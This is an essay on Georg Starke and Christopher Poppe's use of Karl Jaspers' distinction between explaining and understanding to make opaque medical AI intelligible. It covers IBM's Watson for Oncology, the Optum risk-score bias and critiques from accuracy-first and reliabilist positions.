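# Georg Starke and Christopher Poppe on Karl Jaspers: explaining and understanding medical AI

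## Jaspers' distinction and the problem of opaque medical AI

The physician and philosopher Georg Starke and his co-author Christopher Poppe published *Karl Jaspers and artificial neural nets* in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2022. The paper takes up a distinction that the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers (1883–1969) made for psychiatry in 1913, between explaining an event by a general causal rule and understanding how one mental event arises from another in a particular person. Starke and Poppe claim that people who work with opaque medical AI need both.

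### Why deep learning models are black boxes

Much of today's medical AI uses deep learning models. These are artificial neural networks, which use many layers of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph of a mole, into an output, such as a probability of melanoma. The calculations depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which a training program sets automatically. The program compares the model's outputs with the right answers for many example images and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The finished model may contain millions of weights, and few if any of them correspond to something a dermatologist would recognise, such as an irregular border.

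In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in such systems, and Starke and Poppe adopt her list. The first is secrecy, when a company keeps its code or data to itself. The second is users' lack of technical knowledge, since a ward doctor might be given the complete code and still not understand the system. The third is the nature of the model. An engineer who can see every weight can check each multiplication and still have no idea why one mole scored 80% and a similar one 30%. A regulator can force a company to open its files, and a university can teach doctors to read code, but neither measure solves this third problem, which is the only one Starke and Poppe address. A black box, in this sense, is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to it.

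Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods meant to show people why a model gave an output. A common kind, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a layer of colour over the picture. In one simple version, a computer works out how much the melanoma score would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. If the colour falls on a ruler that the photographer laid beside the mole, the user can see that the model is relying on the wrong thing. Colour on the mole itself is much less informative. It shows which pixels influenced the score, but not whether the mole's colour, texture or outline mattered, or why that pointed to cancer.

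Starke and Poppe cite a 2019 analysis by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues on this shortfall. People expect an explanation to be contrastive (why melanoma and not a harmless mole?), selective (a few causes that matter, out of thousands) and social (fitted to the person who asked). A heat map meets these expectations only weakly. Since a full causal account of a deep learning model may be out of reach, Starke and Poppe look to psychiatry, whose practitioners have long had to manage without full causal accounts.

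### From Dilthey to Jaspers

The distinction between explaining and understanding is older than Jaspers and began as a defence of history against physics. Gough (2023), in *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*, traces it to the historian Johann Gustav Droysen, who seems to have taken the word *Verstehen*, understanding, from a Christian tradition of reading scripture. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey gave it its best-known form in 1894: "Nature we explain, but psychic life we understand." Dilthey reasoned that we know natural objects only from outside, through the senses, so we can only observe that some things regularly accompany or follow others and build causal claims from those regularities. But human minds are enough alike that we can also put ourselves in another person's place and reproduce, with skill and imagination, what went on in their mind.

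Also in 1894, Wilhelm Windelband, who later supervised Jaspers' postdoctoral thesis at Heidelberg, distinguished nomothetic sciences, which seek general laws, from idiographic sciences, which seek the particular in its historical form. Dilthey sorted the sciences by their subject matter, but Windelband sorted them by their aims, so both of his kinds can study the same thing. For example, a geologist may treat the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 as an instance of a law, while a historian may treat it as the event that destroyed the city.

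It is unclear how much Jaspers owed directly to Dilthey. Gough finds Jaspers' presentation mostly close to Dilthey's. Yet Schlimme, Paprotny and Brückner (2011), in *Karl Jaspers*, note that Jaspers mentions Dilthey only briefly, in a later book, and that he introduced the distinction with reference to the sociologist Max Weber. They leave open whether he did so out of loyalty to Weber or rivalry with Dilthey. The opening footnote of the text in which he introduced it, his 1913 article on schizophrenia (translated in the *Anthology of German Psychiatric Texts*), singles out Weber and the sociologist Georg Simmel.

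Schmidt (2018) stresses in *The Relevance of Explanatory First-Person Approaches (EFPA) for Understanding Psychopathological Phenomena* that Jaspers rejected Dilthey's slogan that we explain nature but understand the mind. Jaspers held that every real process, bodily or mental, can in principle be explained causally, and that physiologists had already begun to do this for sense perception and for the dependence of speech on certain brain centres. Understanding, he thought, constantly runs into limits. He compared colleagues who thought everything mental could be understood to people who once saw Thor in thunder and lightning.

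### Two steps and four cells

Jaspers wrote his *General Psychopathology* (*Allgemeine Psychopathologie*, 1913) while at the psychiatric hospital in Heidelberg. In the preface, which he reprinted in the third edition (Jaspers, 1923), he describes several approaches to mental illness that are each legitimate and complement one another without interfering. He thought psychiatrists went wrong when they used one approach in place of another.

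In Starke and Poppe's reconstruction of Jaspers' method, the psychiatrist first gathers facts and then looks for connections between them. Each step has a subjective and an objective side.

| | Subjective side | Objective side |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering facts** | Static understanding: picturing and describing what the patient experiences | Observation and tests: behaviour, memory performance, standard rating scales |
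| **Relating facts** | Genetic understanding: grasping how one mental event arises from another in this case | Explaining: linking observed facts by a general causal rule found through repeated observation |

"Genetic" here comes from "genesis" and has nothing to do with genes. Below, "understanding" on its own means genetic understanding, the kind that interests Starke and Poppe.

An invented example is a 54-year-old bookkeeper whose manager wrongly accused her of a serious mistake in front of the whole office and dismissed her. Six weeks later, she comes to a clinic because she hardly sleeps and avoids her friends. For two months she has also been taking high doses of a corticosteroid for an inflammatory disease.

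Static understanding means picturing a patient's experience, distinguishing it from similar ones and giving it a fixed name, while leaving aside where it came from. For example, a patient asked about her days might describe a pressure on waking and a feeling that people on the tram are looking at her. The psychiatrist then needs to find out whether that feeling is a suspicion she can shake off or a certainty. In a 1912 article, Jaspers listed three ways to learn about such experiences: observing the patient's gestures and behaviour, questioning the patient directly, and reading written self-descriptions. He knew how hard this could be. When one patient was asked whether a sensation in his hip was a twitching, he said it was "twutching" instead.

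The objective facts about the bookkeeper are that she moves slowly, has lost five kilos, recalls four words out of ten in a memory test and scores high on a depression scale. Another clinician could repeat these measurements and compare her with other patients.

Now the psychiatrist looks for connections. Someone whom a manager has shamed in public feels humiliated, and a humiliated person avoids others. Gough quotes Jaspers' own examples of genetic understanding, a man who is angry because someone attacked him and a lover who is jealous because of a betrayal. Jaspers thought such connections self-evident. We may first notice one in a particular person, but more cases do not make it more evident. Jaspers also distinguished genetic understanding from grasping an argument, where one thought follows logically from another. A psychiatrist who can reconstruct the bookkeeper's reasoning has understood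 what she said, but understands her only by seeing how her thoughts grew out of her moods, wishes and fears. Maile (2024), in *Open-mindedness and phenomenological psychopathology*, quotes Jaspers calling rational understanding "merely an aid to psychology".

The corticosteroid may be connected to the bookkeeper's sleeplessness in a different way. Doctors have observed in many patients that high doses of these drugs can cause sleeplessness and low mood, and her case may fall under that rule. This kind of explanation doesn't depend on the connection making sense to her or anyone else. Jaspers' example was a mood brought on by drinking alcohol. He added that psychology had not yet got beyond such rules, whereas chemists could derive theirs from a theory of atoms.

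The psychiatrist may use both approaches with the same patient, and Jaspers held that psychologists can hardly avoid doing so. But he wrote in the 1913 article that explaining a connection does not make it more understandable, nor does understanding it explain it any further. He thought it conceivable that someone could both understand and explain the same mental process, but he knew of no case where anyone had. In the bookkeeper's case, the two approaches apply to different parts of her condition, her withdrawal from friends and her lack of sleep. Jaspers' view is awkward for anyone who wants to call explaining and understanding complementary, because it allows both to be used but does not allow either to confirm the other.

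### Causality from within and from without

Jaspers called genuine causal connections, which observers establish through regularities, "causality from without". He called the intelligible connections between mental events "causality from within", a label he borrowed from others, warning that "causality" is only a figure of speech there. He saw an "unbridgeable chasm" between the two.

If he meant this literally, and humiliation did not in any real sense cause the bookkeeper to withdraw, it is unclear what the psychiatrist knows by understanding her withdrawal. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pressed this objection against Jaspers and his followers. An onlooker may join two events in a life that share a theme into a story, even though one had no influence on the other. Grünbaum wrote that such accounts are, at worst, "mere cock-and-bull stories".

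Hoerl (2013), in *Jaspers on explaining and understanding in psychiatry*, proposes a solution. He notes that Jaspers constantly uses causal language for understandable connections, as when one event "emerges" from another, people react, or feelings grow out of situations. So perhaps explaining and understanding both lead to causal claims, but of different kinds. "Taking paracetamol causes headaches" is a general causal claim, which links types of events. "David's taking paracetamol caused him to have a headache" is a singular causal claim about one occasion, and it could be true even if paracetamol hardly ever has that effect. On Hoerl's reading, explaining yields general causal claims, while understanding concerns singular causation between events in a person's mental life.

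Hoerl draws here on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that causation consists in an effect deriving from its cause, and that laws and regularities are not part of this derivation. If she is right, general rules in psychology hold only because many singular causal connections do. Hoerl makes clear that her view has strong opponents among philosophers of causation.

Starke and Poppe accept Hoerl's reading, and they think it mirrors the contrast between causality from within and from without. This use of Jaspers is reasonable, but it amends him. In the 1913 text, Jaspers denies that causality from within is causality at all, whereas Hoerl treats it as real causation. The advantage is that understanding can then be right or wrong about what happened, for example about whether the bookkeeper withdrew because of the scene in the office. *Values and the singular aims of idiographic inquiry*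 (2017) denies that singular causation also captures what Windelband meant by idiographic knowledge, and suggests that "idiographic" describes the aim of an inquiry instead of the content of a special kind of judgement.

### How far understanding can be trusted

A connection can be self-evident and still not hold in a particular case. Jaspers gave the example of suicide. It is easy to understand how gloomy autumn weather might lead someone to wish for death, yet suicides peak in spring. For Jaspers, these figures contradict the assumption that the connection holds often, but it may still hold for some actual person. Similarly, it is understandable that people steal when bread becomes expensive, but only counting can establish how often they do. Hoerl sees his distinction here, since a factor can lead to an event in one case even if events of that type are generally more likely under other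 conditions.

Jaspers took his other example from Friedrich Nietzsche, who argued in *On the Genealogy of Morality* that moral demands and religions of redemption arise from people's awareness of their own weakness and misery, as a roundabout way of satisfying their desire for power. Jaspers found this convincing as a connection between states of mind, but pointed out that it may be false as a history of Christianity, which Nietzsche also meant it to be. He even allowed that a poet might convincingly portray connections that had never occurred in anyone. Following Weber, he called understandable connections ideal types, meaning patterns used to measure how far an actual case fits them.

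Whether the pattern fits depends on ordinary evidence about what the person said, did and wrote, and how they lived. Without that evidence, the psychiatrist has only an interpretation (*Deuten*). If the psychiatrist knows only that the bookkeeper lost her job and now avoids people, the story about humiliation is an interpretation. Letters in which she dwells on the scene in the office would bring it closer to understanding. If her friends report that she stopped seeing them a month before the dismissal, the story is wrong about how her withdrawal began, however plausible it sounded.

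Hoerl compares the difference between understanding and interpretation to that between knowledge and mere belief. Understanding captures a fact about the patient, whereas an interpretation may not, and a person who has only an interpretation may not realize it. Jaspers drew the line less sharply in his 1913 article. He held that the evidence about a real person is never complete, so all understanding of actual cases remains interpretation to some extent. Starke and Poppe also concede that the two are hard to tell apart when knowledge is incomplete.

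Jaspers regularly used Sigmund Freud as an example of someone who ignored the difference between explaining and understanding. In Jaspers' reading, Freud took meaningful connections between conscious experiences, projected them into an unconscious that nobody experiences, and treated them there as causal laws. Jaspers thought this produced only "as if" understanding, which might help to order observations but gave no insight into the patient.

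Some symptoms cannot be understood at all. A person with Cotard delusion believes they are dead, and someone with Capgras delusion believes a perfect impostor has replaced their spouse. According to Gough, who considers the distinction between explaining and understanding unhelpful, Jaspers held that neither biography nor empathy could show how such beliefs arose, and left the search for their causes to biologists.

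Jaspers later gave up the strict opposition of 1913. He completely rewrote *General Psychopathology* in 1941 and 1942, when the Nazi government had banned him from publishing, and published the new version in 1946. Schlimme and colleagues describe this as a change from a strict dualism of methods to a critical attitude towards method as such. By then he thought of human beings in terms of their freedom, which no method could fully grasp. Schmidt adds that he became more sceptical of genetic understanding in particular and came to deny that it had a scientific function. Starke and Poppe quote the 1946 edition in their own translation and note that his views had changed, but they keep to the early scheme because they find it the most instructive for medical machine learning.

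## Starke and Poppe's case for using both explaining and understanding

### Borrowing from psychiatry

Starke and Poppe accept that a reliable black box can be a trustworthy medical tool, but they still want people to have some grasp of why it behaves as it does. Developers need this to find systematic mistakes, doctors need it when they ask for informed consent, and patients may need it to contest a diagnosis. A full causal account would have to include what a model would have done if things had been different, and Starke and Poppe agree with the philosopher Andrés Páez that this may be impossible for deep learning. They therefore turn to psychiatry, where full causal accounts are also rare.

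Starke and Poppe base their argument on a problem that psychiatry and medical AI share, without assuming that a neural network resembles a mind. But Jaspers devised his methods for minds, and they may not all apply to neural networks. Starke and Poppe fill three of his four cells.

Objective facts are the easy case because people can test a model. They can measure its performance, such as how many moles with a known diagnosis it classifies correctly. They can observe its behaviour in different settings, such as a hospital that uses other cameras. They can also study its products, such as the texts written by a language model like GPT-3, though a classifier that returns one percentage leaves little to study.

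Starke and Poppe conclude that Jaspers's concept of static understanding offers nothing new for medical AI. In static understanding, a psychiatrist pictures what a patient feels, which she can do because she has feelings of her own. To do the same with a model, she would have to assume that it has a largely humanlike mind and a similar capacity for consciousness, and Starke and Poppe write that current models seem to lack both.

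Genetic understanding connects mental events, but a model without experiences has no mental events. Starke and Poppe therefore connect the model's training to its later behaviour.

### Training history as a genealogy

Starke and Poppe use "explaining" in roughly Jaspers' sense. Much of explainable AI already aims at general causal claims, and they see visualisations of how much weight each factor carried as a step in that direction. Models that learn causal mechanisms would fit Jaspers' definition even better. But deep learning allows such explanations only to a limited extent, and Starke and Poppe want understanding to complement them.

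Starke and Poppe take Nietzsche's genealogy of morality as their template for understanding. People could similarly make an AI model's behaviour intelligible by looking at its training history, meaning what data its developers used, where the data came from, who chose them and for what purpose.

A classifier trained to tell melanomas from harmless moles using only photographs of white patients may do very badly on Black patients. A user can see why without knowing any of its weights. They can draw on their own experience of learning to recognize that a dermatologist who had seen only light skin during training would have the same trouble. Starke and Poppe count this as causality from within.

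The inference is sensible, but it probably isn't understanding in Jaspers' sense. Engineers know from repeated observation that models tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Someone who applies this general rule to the melanoma classifier is explaining its failure. The comparison with a dermatologist makes the rule easier to grasp, but it can mislead, because a dermatologist would probably notice that she was unfamiliar with the kind of skin she was examining, whereas the classifier might still return high percentages.

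Starke and Poppe's example of a genealogy that researchers have carried out concerns ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled photographs that developers have used to train and compare image classifiers. In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), Emily Denton and colleagues studied the major texts about ImageNet's creation and impact. They found that the assumptions behind it rest on three themes: gathering ever more data, constructing meaning by computation, and keeping some of the labour on the data invisible. This genealogy is closer to Nietzsche's than the melanoma case is, since it concerns people and what they valued. But it is further from any particular output, so a user could know that ImageNet's makers wanted a very large collection without knowing why a classifier mistook a particular dog for a wolf.

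Prototypes are training examples that a user can compare with a new case. In a method by Plamen Angelov and Eduardo Soares, a computer represents each training image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. It then finds local peaks in the density of these points and uses the actual training image at each peak as a prototype. A user examining a new mole can look at the nearest prototypes, much as a dermatologist recalls earlier patients. The comparison can mislead, because the model may place two moles close together on the basis of lighting while the user assumes that their borders matter.

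Starke and Poppe warn that a dataset's genealogy or its prototypes can mislead, as Nietzsche's story can. They ask people to check their understanding against the program's design and behaviour, and not to turn that understanding into a general causal rule.

### Watson for Oncology

Starke and Poppe's worked example is Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals worldwide. For each patient, it sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended".

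Following Jaspers, Starke and Poppe would first collect facts about how the developers chose and optimised the model, which data they used, how it performed on different groups of patients, and which factors influenced its output most. They then turn to gastric cancer, where IBM's Watson agreed with teams of Asian specialists in only 29.9% of cases. They find this immediately plausible once one knows that IBM trained and validated the program in the United States. Chinese and American doctors differ in how they operate on gastric cancer and in the drugs they give afterwards, and some of the drugs Watson recommended were outdated by Korean standards.

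The 29.9% agreement rate between Watson and specialists on gastric cancer is correct, but it rests on few patients and a strict definition of agreement. It comes from *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, in which Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Only 107 of the patients had gastric cancer, and they came from one Korean and one Chinese study. The Korean study, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), covered 65 patients with advanced disease at a single hospital. The 29.9% counts only the cases in which the specialists chose a treatment that Watson had marked "Recommended". If treatments marked "For consideration" also count as agreement, the rate is 57.9%. Gastric cancer has the lowest agreement of all the cancers in the analysis by either measure.

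A comparison with colon cancer supports Starke and Poppe's account. Zhou and colleagues note that Eastern and Western doctors choose more similar drugs for colon cancer, and the program agreed with local doctors clearly more often there. The program had the same American training in both cases, so the difference between local and American practice could well be why agreement differed.

The contrast between an American program and Asian doctors is too coarse to explain all the results. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites reviews from Thailand that found between 71% and 82% agreement on gastric cancer, well above even the higher figure for Korea and China. An unpublished Danish study found agreement of only about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the product. Perhaps Thai oncologists follow American guidelines more closely than Korean oncologists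 do, but someone would have to check, because the program's training history alone cannot show whether they do.

Starke and Poppe themselves raise a rival account, that the disagreement on gastric cancer might come from how common certain mutations are in different populations, as researchers have reported for lung cancer. Zhou and colleagues report that about 15% of lung cancer cases in Europe and America involve a mutation in the EGFR gene, compared with more than 50% in China. They present this difference as one reason why guidelines differ between countries, so for lung cancer the two accounts are largely compatible. Chinese doctors often use two local drugs that Watson did not offer. One Chinese group estimated that adding them to Watson's options could raise agreement on lung cancer from 65.8% to 93.2%.

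The causes are just as hard to separate for gastric cancer. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a later study with 39% agreement for tumours that test positive for HER2, a protein that drives growth, and 56.1% for the rest. The gap looks biological, but money and guidelines may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues report that Chinese breast cancer patients often have to start with chemotherapy because trastuzumab, a standard drug against HER2, is too expensive.

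Watson's disagreement with doctors also doesn't show that its gastric cancer recommendations were wrong, although Starke and Poppe call them "problematic". In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, the source of the HER2 figures, Tian, Liu and colleagues found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived longer. After adjustment for other factors, their risk of death at any given time was about a third of the other patients'. This doesn't prove that Watson was right, since doctors may have departed from standard treatment mainly for patients who were too frail for it. But it shows that an agreement rate is little evidence of whose recommendation was better.

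### What went into the program

Starke and Poppe say one would need to look closely at the health records IBM used for training. Journalists had already found that doctors' opinions mattered more than the records. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT carried in Scientific American, describes how a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering told the program which treatments to recommend for which patients, even where the evidence was thin. One of the lead trainers called the result "a very unapologetic bias". The training did not take into account whether patients had lived or died. The program searched published studies, but only to provide background for a recommendation.

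Accounts differ on how much, if at all, the trainers used real patients. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), IBM's own documents largely attributed bad recommendations to training with a small number of hypothetical patients. IBM objected that this picture was neither accurate nor timely (Morris, 2018). Memorial Sloan Kettering told Advisory Board (2018) that it had originally used real patients' data, before IBM opted for synthetic cases. It also said it believed the unsafe recommendations had arisen in testing, not in the care of actual patients.

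This history strengthens the case for understanding Watson by its training. A program that reproduces the preferences of doctors in New York will disagree with doctors in Korea wherever the two groups disagree. But the history also weakens Starke and Poppe's hopes for explaining. They thought it conceivable that researchers looking for a general causal rule behind the program's decisions might discover new genetic causes of some types of cancer. If the program was trained on doctors' preferences, researchers would mostly learn what those doctors already believed.

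It also makes Watson an odd example of a black box. IBM knew much of what outsiders failed to grasp about Watson but did not make it clear. The paper had set aside this kind of opacity, which comes from secrecy, at the start.

IBM had shelved the product by the time the paper appeared (Lohr 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*). In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health division's data and products to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, according to AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. Nobody can now load Korean guidelines into the program to see whether the disagreement disappears.

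### Which details help, and whom

Starke and Poppe suggest telling people who use a medical AI system the facts they can relate to their own reasoning, such as who trained the model, where, on what data and with what intentions. Many technical facts probably don't help. Their examples are the number of hidden layers, the use of gradient descent to adjust the weights, and the choice of activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input).

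The reporting on Watson supports Starke and Poppe's case. Scientific American reported that, according to a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, staff described the program to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Naming the one New York hospital involved would have corrected this mistake more effectively than any detail about the software's architecture, which would not have corrected it at all.

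Starke and Poppe conclude from this that combining explaining with understanding has three benefits. One is that understanding can supply hypotheses for researchers to test in their search for causal explanations. The estimate about the two Chinese lung cancer drugs illustrates how this might work. Doctors had a plausible idea about why they and the program disagreed, and they worked out how much of the disagreement it could account for. Jaspers could have accepted this use of understanding, because the evidence for the causal claim comes from the test, not from the plausibility of the idea.

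Using both approaches also helps different audiences. Experts can use technical explanations to assess and improve a system, while patients and doctors without training in computer science may gain at least a partial grasp of it through understanding. The claim that people need both approaches is therefore more modest than it first sounds, because an individual doctor may get by mostly with understanding as long as someone else has done the explaining. The doctor still needs background knowledge. For example, learning that a system was "trained in New York" helps only a person who knows that gastric cancer treatment in New York differs from treatment in Seoul.

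Finally, Starke and Poppe draw on the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who hold that a model can be trustworthy either because its reasoning process aligns with human reasoning or for external reasons, which people establish by observing it from outside. Starke and Poppe associate the first, internal route with understanding and the second, external route with explaining.

Neither assignment fits well. A doctor who learns that a melanoma classifier's training images showed only white patients knows when to distrust it, but not whether it judges moles by their borders, as she would. A hospital that measures the classifier's accuracy has an objective fact but no causal rule yet, so by the paper's own scheme it has not explained anything. Starke and Poppe also relate their proposal to Emily Sullivan's work on link uncertainty, since the evidence linking a model to its subject is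 much weaker for depression than for cancer in a tissue sample.

### Openness and warranted trust

Starke and Poppe ask developers to share the facts about their systems as openly as possible, because without them nobody can begin to explain or understand a system. Starke gave openness a more central place in a 2025 comment in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, calling open communication "a moral imperative" in its title. The title's opening words, "More to Know Could Not be More to Trust", come from Shakespeare's *All's Well That Ends Well*, where a sick king lets a young woman treat him without asking further where she came from.

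How much to disclose is a separate problem. Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* imagines a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitizer supplier, and argues that a notice on every bottle would be pointless. If hospitals had to disclose and explain every use of AI, the notices would soon overwhelm patients and staff. Hospitals could use Starke and Poppe's list of helpful details to choose what to include, but the list does not settle when they should tell a patient anything.

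*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, published the same year by Starke, Gille and colleagues, reports the views of 18 specialists who first met at a workshop in Lausanne in 2022. Two of their points already appear in the 2022 paper. The specialists recommend that companies communicate openly about how their systems are designed and trained, with a level of detail suited to the audience, whether patients, doctors or health economists. They also observe that a technically accurate explanation is of little use in the clinic if it has no clear connection to clinical knowledge.

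One of their five cases shows the value of such openness better than Watson does. Software from the American company Optum was meant to direct extra care to the patients who would need it most. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, although race was not among its inputs. The developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and cost was not a neutral measure. A hospital manager can grasp this failure from that one design decision, without knowing how the model works internally. Starke and colleagues conclude that trust in such a system may not require transparency about its algorithm, but does require openness about the design decisions and value choices behind it.

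The consensus has a different goal from the 2022 paper, which treats explaining and understanding as ways to make a system more trustworthy and to foster trust. The consensus endorses only warranted trust, meaning trust that a system merits, and emphasizes trustworthy use of AI by hospitals and other institutions. Marketing can raise trust without improving a system, and by the same reasoning, so could a convincing story about how a model learned.

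In a more recent editorial, *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose including some of this information in the output itself. They want medical AI to show a prediction's uncertainty and its dependence on particular, possibly limited, data sources. A melanoma classifier built this way could warn a doctor photographing a dark-skinned patient that its data lacks such patients. *Computer Says* is also firmer than the 2022 paper about the empty cell in Jaspers' scheme. Starke and Poppe wrote that current models seem to lack consciousness, whereas the editorial holds that AI systems cannot have it.

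## Positions that dispute their premises

Starke and Poppe's proposal depends on several claims that other writers reject: that doctors should want more from medical AI than accuracy, that people cannot fully explain deep learning models, that human terms are safe to use for machines, and that Jaspers' distinction is worth keeping. None of these writers set out to answer the paper, and most wrote before it appeared or were writing about something else.

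### When accuracy is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should put a system's diagnostic or predictive accuracy ahead of its explainability. London opposes the demand that a system, or the expert who relies on it, justify each recommendation by the causal relationships and principles of the field, because medicine itself often fails to meet it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they prescribe lithium although nobody can fully explain why it helps. In both cases, good evidence that the drug worked was enough to justify prescribing it.

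The lithium example is awkward for Starke and Poppe because they took psychiatry as their model. Psychiatrists make up for missing causal explanations partly by understanding their patients, but also by running trials of drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood. So the comparison with psychiatry supports London at least as well as it supports them. *Artificial intelligence under scrutiny*, a German article on testing medical AI, acknowledges that medical decisions are not always transparent but argues that using AI whose decisions can't be traced is neither legally feasible nor ethically desirable. The legal point may determine what hospitals can do in Germany, but it doesn't show that London is wrong about what counts as good evidence.

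Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an argument against explanatory tools. Suppose a second program draws a heat map of what a melanoma classifier relied on, and a doctor believes the map shows how the classifier works. The second program may be as opaque as the first, so she has no better grounds for trusting the map than for trusting the classifier. This shows that a heat map needs evidence of its own, but the argument goes too far, because someone can test the map without inspecting the program that drew it. If the map highlights a ruler in the photograph, for example, they can cover the ruler and see whether the classifier's score falls.

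Durán and Jongsma look for that evidence outside the model. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people may believe a system's results if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Signs of reliability include checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They compare doctors who use such systems with doctors who operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them but are still responsible for mistakes. They also list transparency as a sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

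Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor with a trustworthy result must still decide how to act on it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and a more accurate algorithm would not settle which of them is right.

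Starke and Poppe accept much of the accuracy-first view, but they could best answer it by saying that a system's reliability always depends on the patients and the place. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A doctor at a third hospital needs to know which of these two her own hospital resembles. Until it has run its own tests, the program's training history is one of the few things she can go by.

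A good record can also go out of date. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how an update has changed a model's behaviour. If a hospital has tracked a melanoma classifier for three years and the developer then retrains it, the record describes the old version. With a list of the images the developer added, doctors would know where to look for new mistakes, but not whether there are any.

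A reliabilist could accept all this and count training history as further evidence about reliability. Understanding would then be a useful addition to the accuracy-first view, but Starke and Poppe want more than that.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) attack that view more directly in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They argue that a doctor who relies on a reliable but opaque system may still lack knowledge. In their example, a system predicts a patient's risk that her breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and the belief he forms is true. But such systems can malfunction, he cannot check the output, and the stakes are high, so from his perspective the belief could easily have been false. His belief is true by luck and therefore isn't knowledge, just as someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment doesn't know the time.

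This argument is hard to limit to AI. A doctor who reads a potassium level off a laboratory machine may not know how the machine works, yet most people would say that she knows the level. Perhaps the difference is that she can ask the laboratory to repeat the test by another method, whereas nobody can check a prediction about the next ten years. In any case, knowing the training history would not help the doctor in the example tell whether the system is malfunctioning today. If he learns that the developers used data from similar patients, he gains one more reason to think that the system is generally reliable, which he already believed. Schmidt and colleagues therefore challenge London's position but give little support to Starke and Poppe's.

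Starke and Poppe have a better reply in link uncertainty, the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term for how poorly the evidence connects a model to the thing it is about. She distinguishes this from uncertainty about how the model works inside. Starke and Poppe contrast a program that diagnoses cancer from tissue samples with one that diagnoses major depressive disorder. Pathologists know fairly well how many cancers arise and what they look like under a microscope. If the cancer program is 95% accurate, it nearly always gives the diagnosis that the tissue supports. Nobody has a comparable test for depression, so developers would probably treat psychiatrists' diagnoses as the right answers. A program with 95% accuracy would then agree with those psychiatrists in 95% of cases, including cases where they were wrong.

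The two programs could be equally opaque and have the same reported accuracy, but that figure is much weaker support for the one that diagnoses depression. Similarly, the Optum software could have predicted the cost of every patient's care perfectly and still misjudged who needed help. London's aspirin example avoids this problem because patients can tell whether their pain has gone. Training history is of limited help here too. It can show a doctor whose diagnoses the depression program reproduces, but whether those diagnoses were right is a question about depression that more openness about the software won't answer.

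### Explaining a neural network after all

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject the view, which Starke and Poppe take from Andrés Páez, that a full causal explanation of a deep learning model may be impossible. They argue that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to anything else.

| Account | What an explanation provides | Example from Erasmus and colleagues |
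|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A law and particular facts from which the event follows logically | Magnetic fields attract iron, and someone brought a magnet close, so the steel bearing moved |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law that makes the event more probable | A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, and this patient has the mutation |
| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions that led to the event | Two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel the noise |
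| New mechanist | The parts and activities that regularly bring the event about | Ribosomes, RNA and other molecules interact to make a protein |

For the melanoma classifier, a deductive explanation could list every weight, every neuron's formula and every pixel value, and derive the score of 80% from them. It would run to millions of lines, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that it would still be an explanation. If someone replaces one law in an explanation with a hundred laws that together imply it, the conclusion still follows, although the explanation is harder to understand. On their view, people who ask for "explainable" AI usually want interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

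They have a good case against Páez, because engineers can often easily check what a computer program would have done in other circumstances. For example, an engineer can darken the mole in the photograph and run the classifier again.

Starke and Poppe can concede most of this and still say that nobody can follow a derivation with millions of lines. Such a derivation also isn't an explanation in Jaspers' sense, because it covers one photograph and nobody arrives at it by observing a regularity in repeated cases. However, they would have to be more careful about what deep learning rules out. It allows many explanations, but few of them are both general and short enough for a person to grasp.

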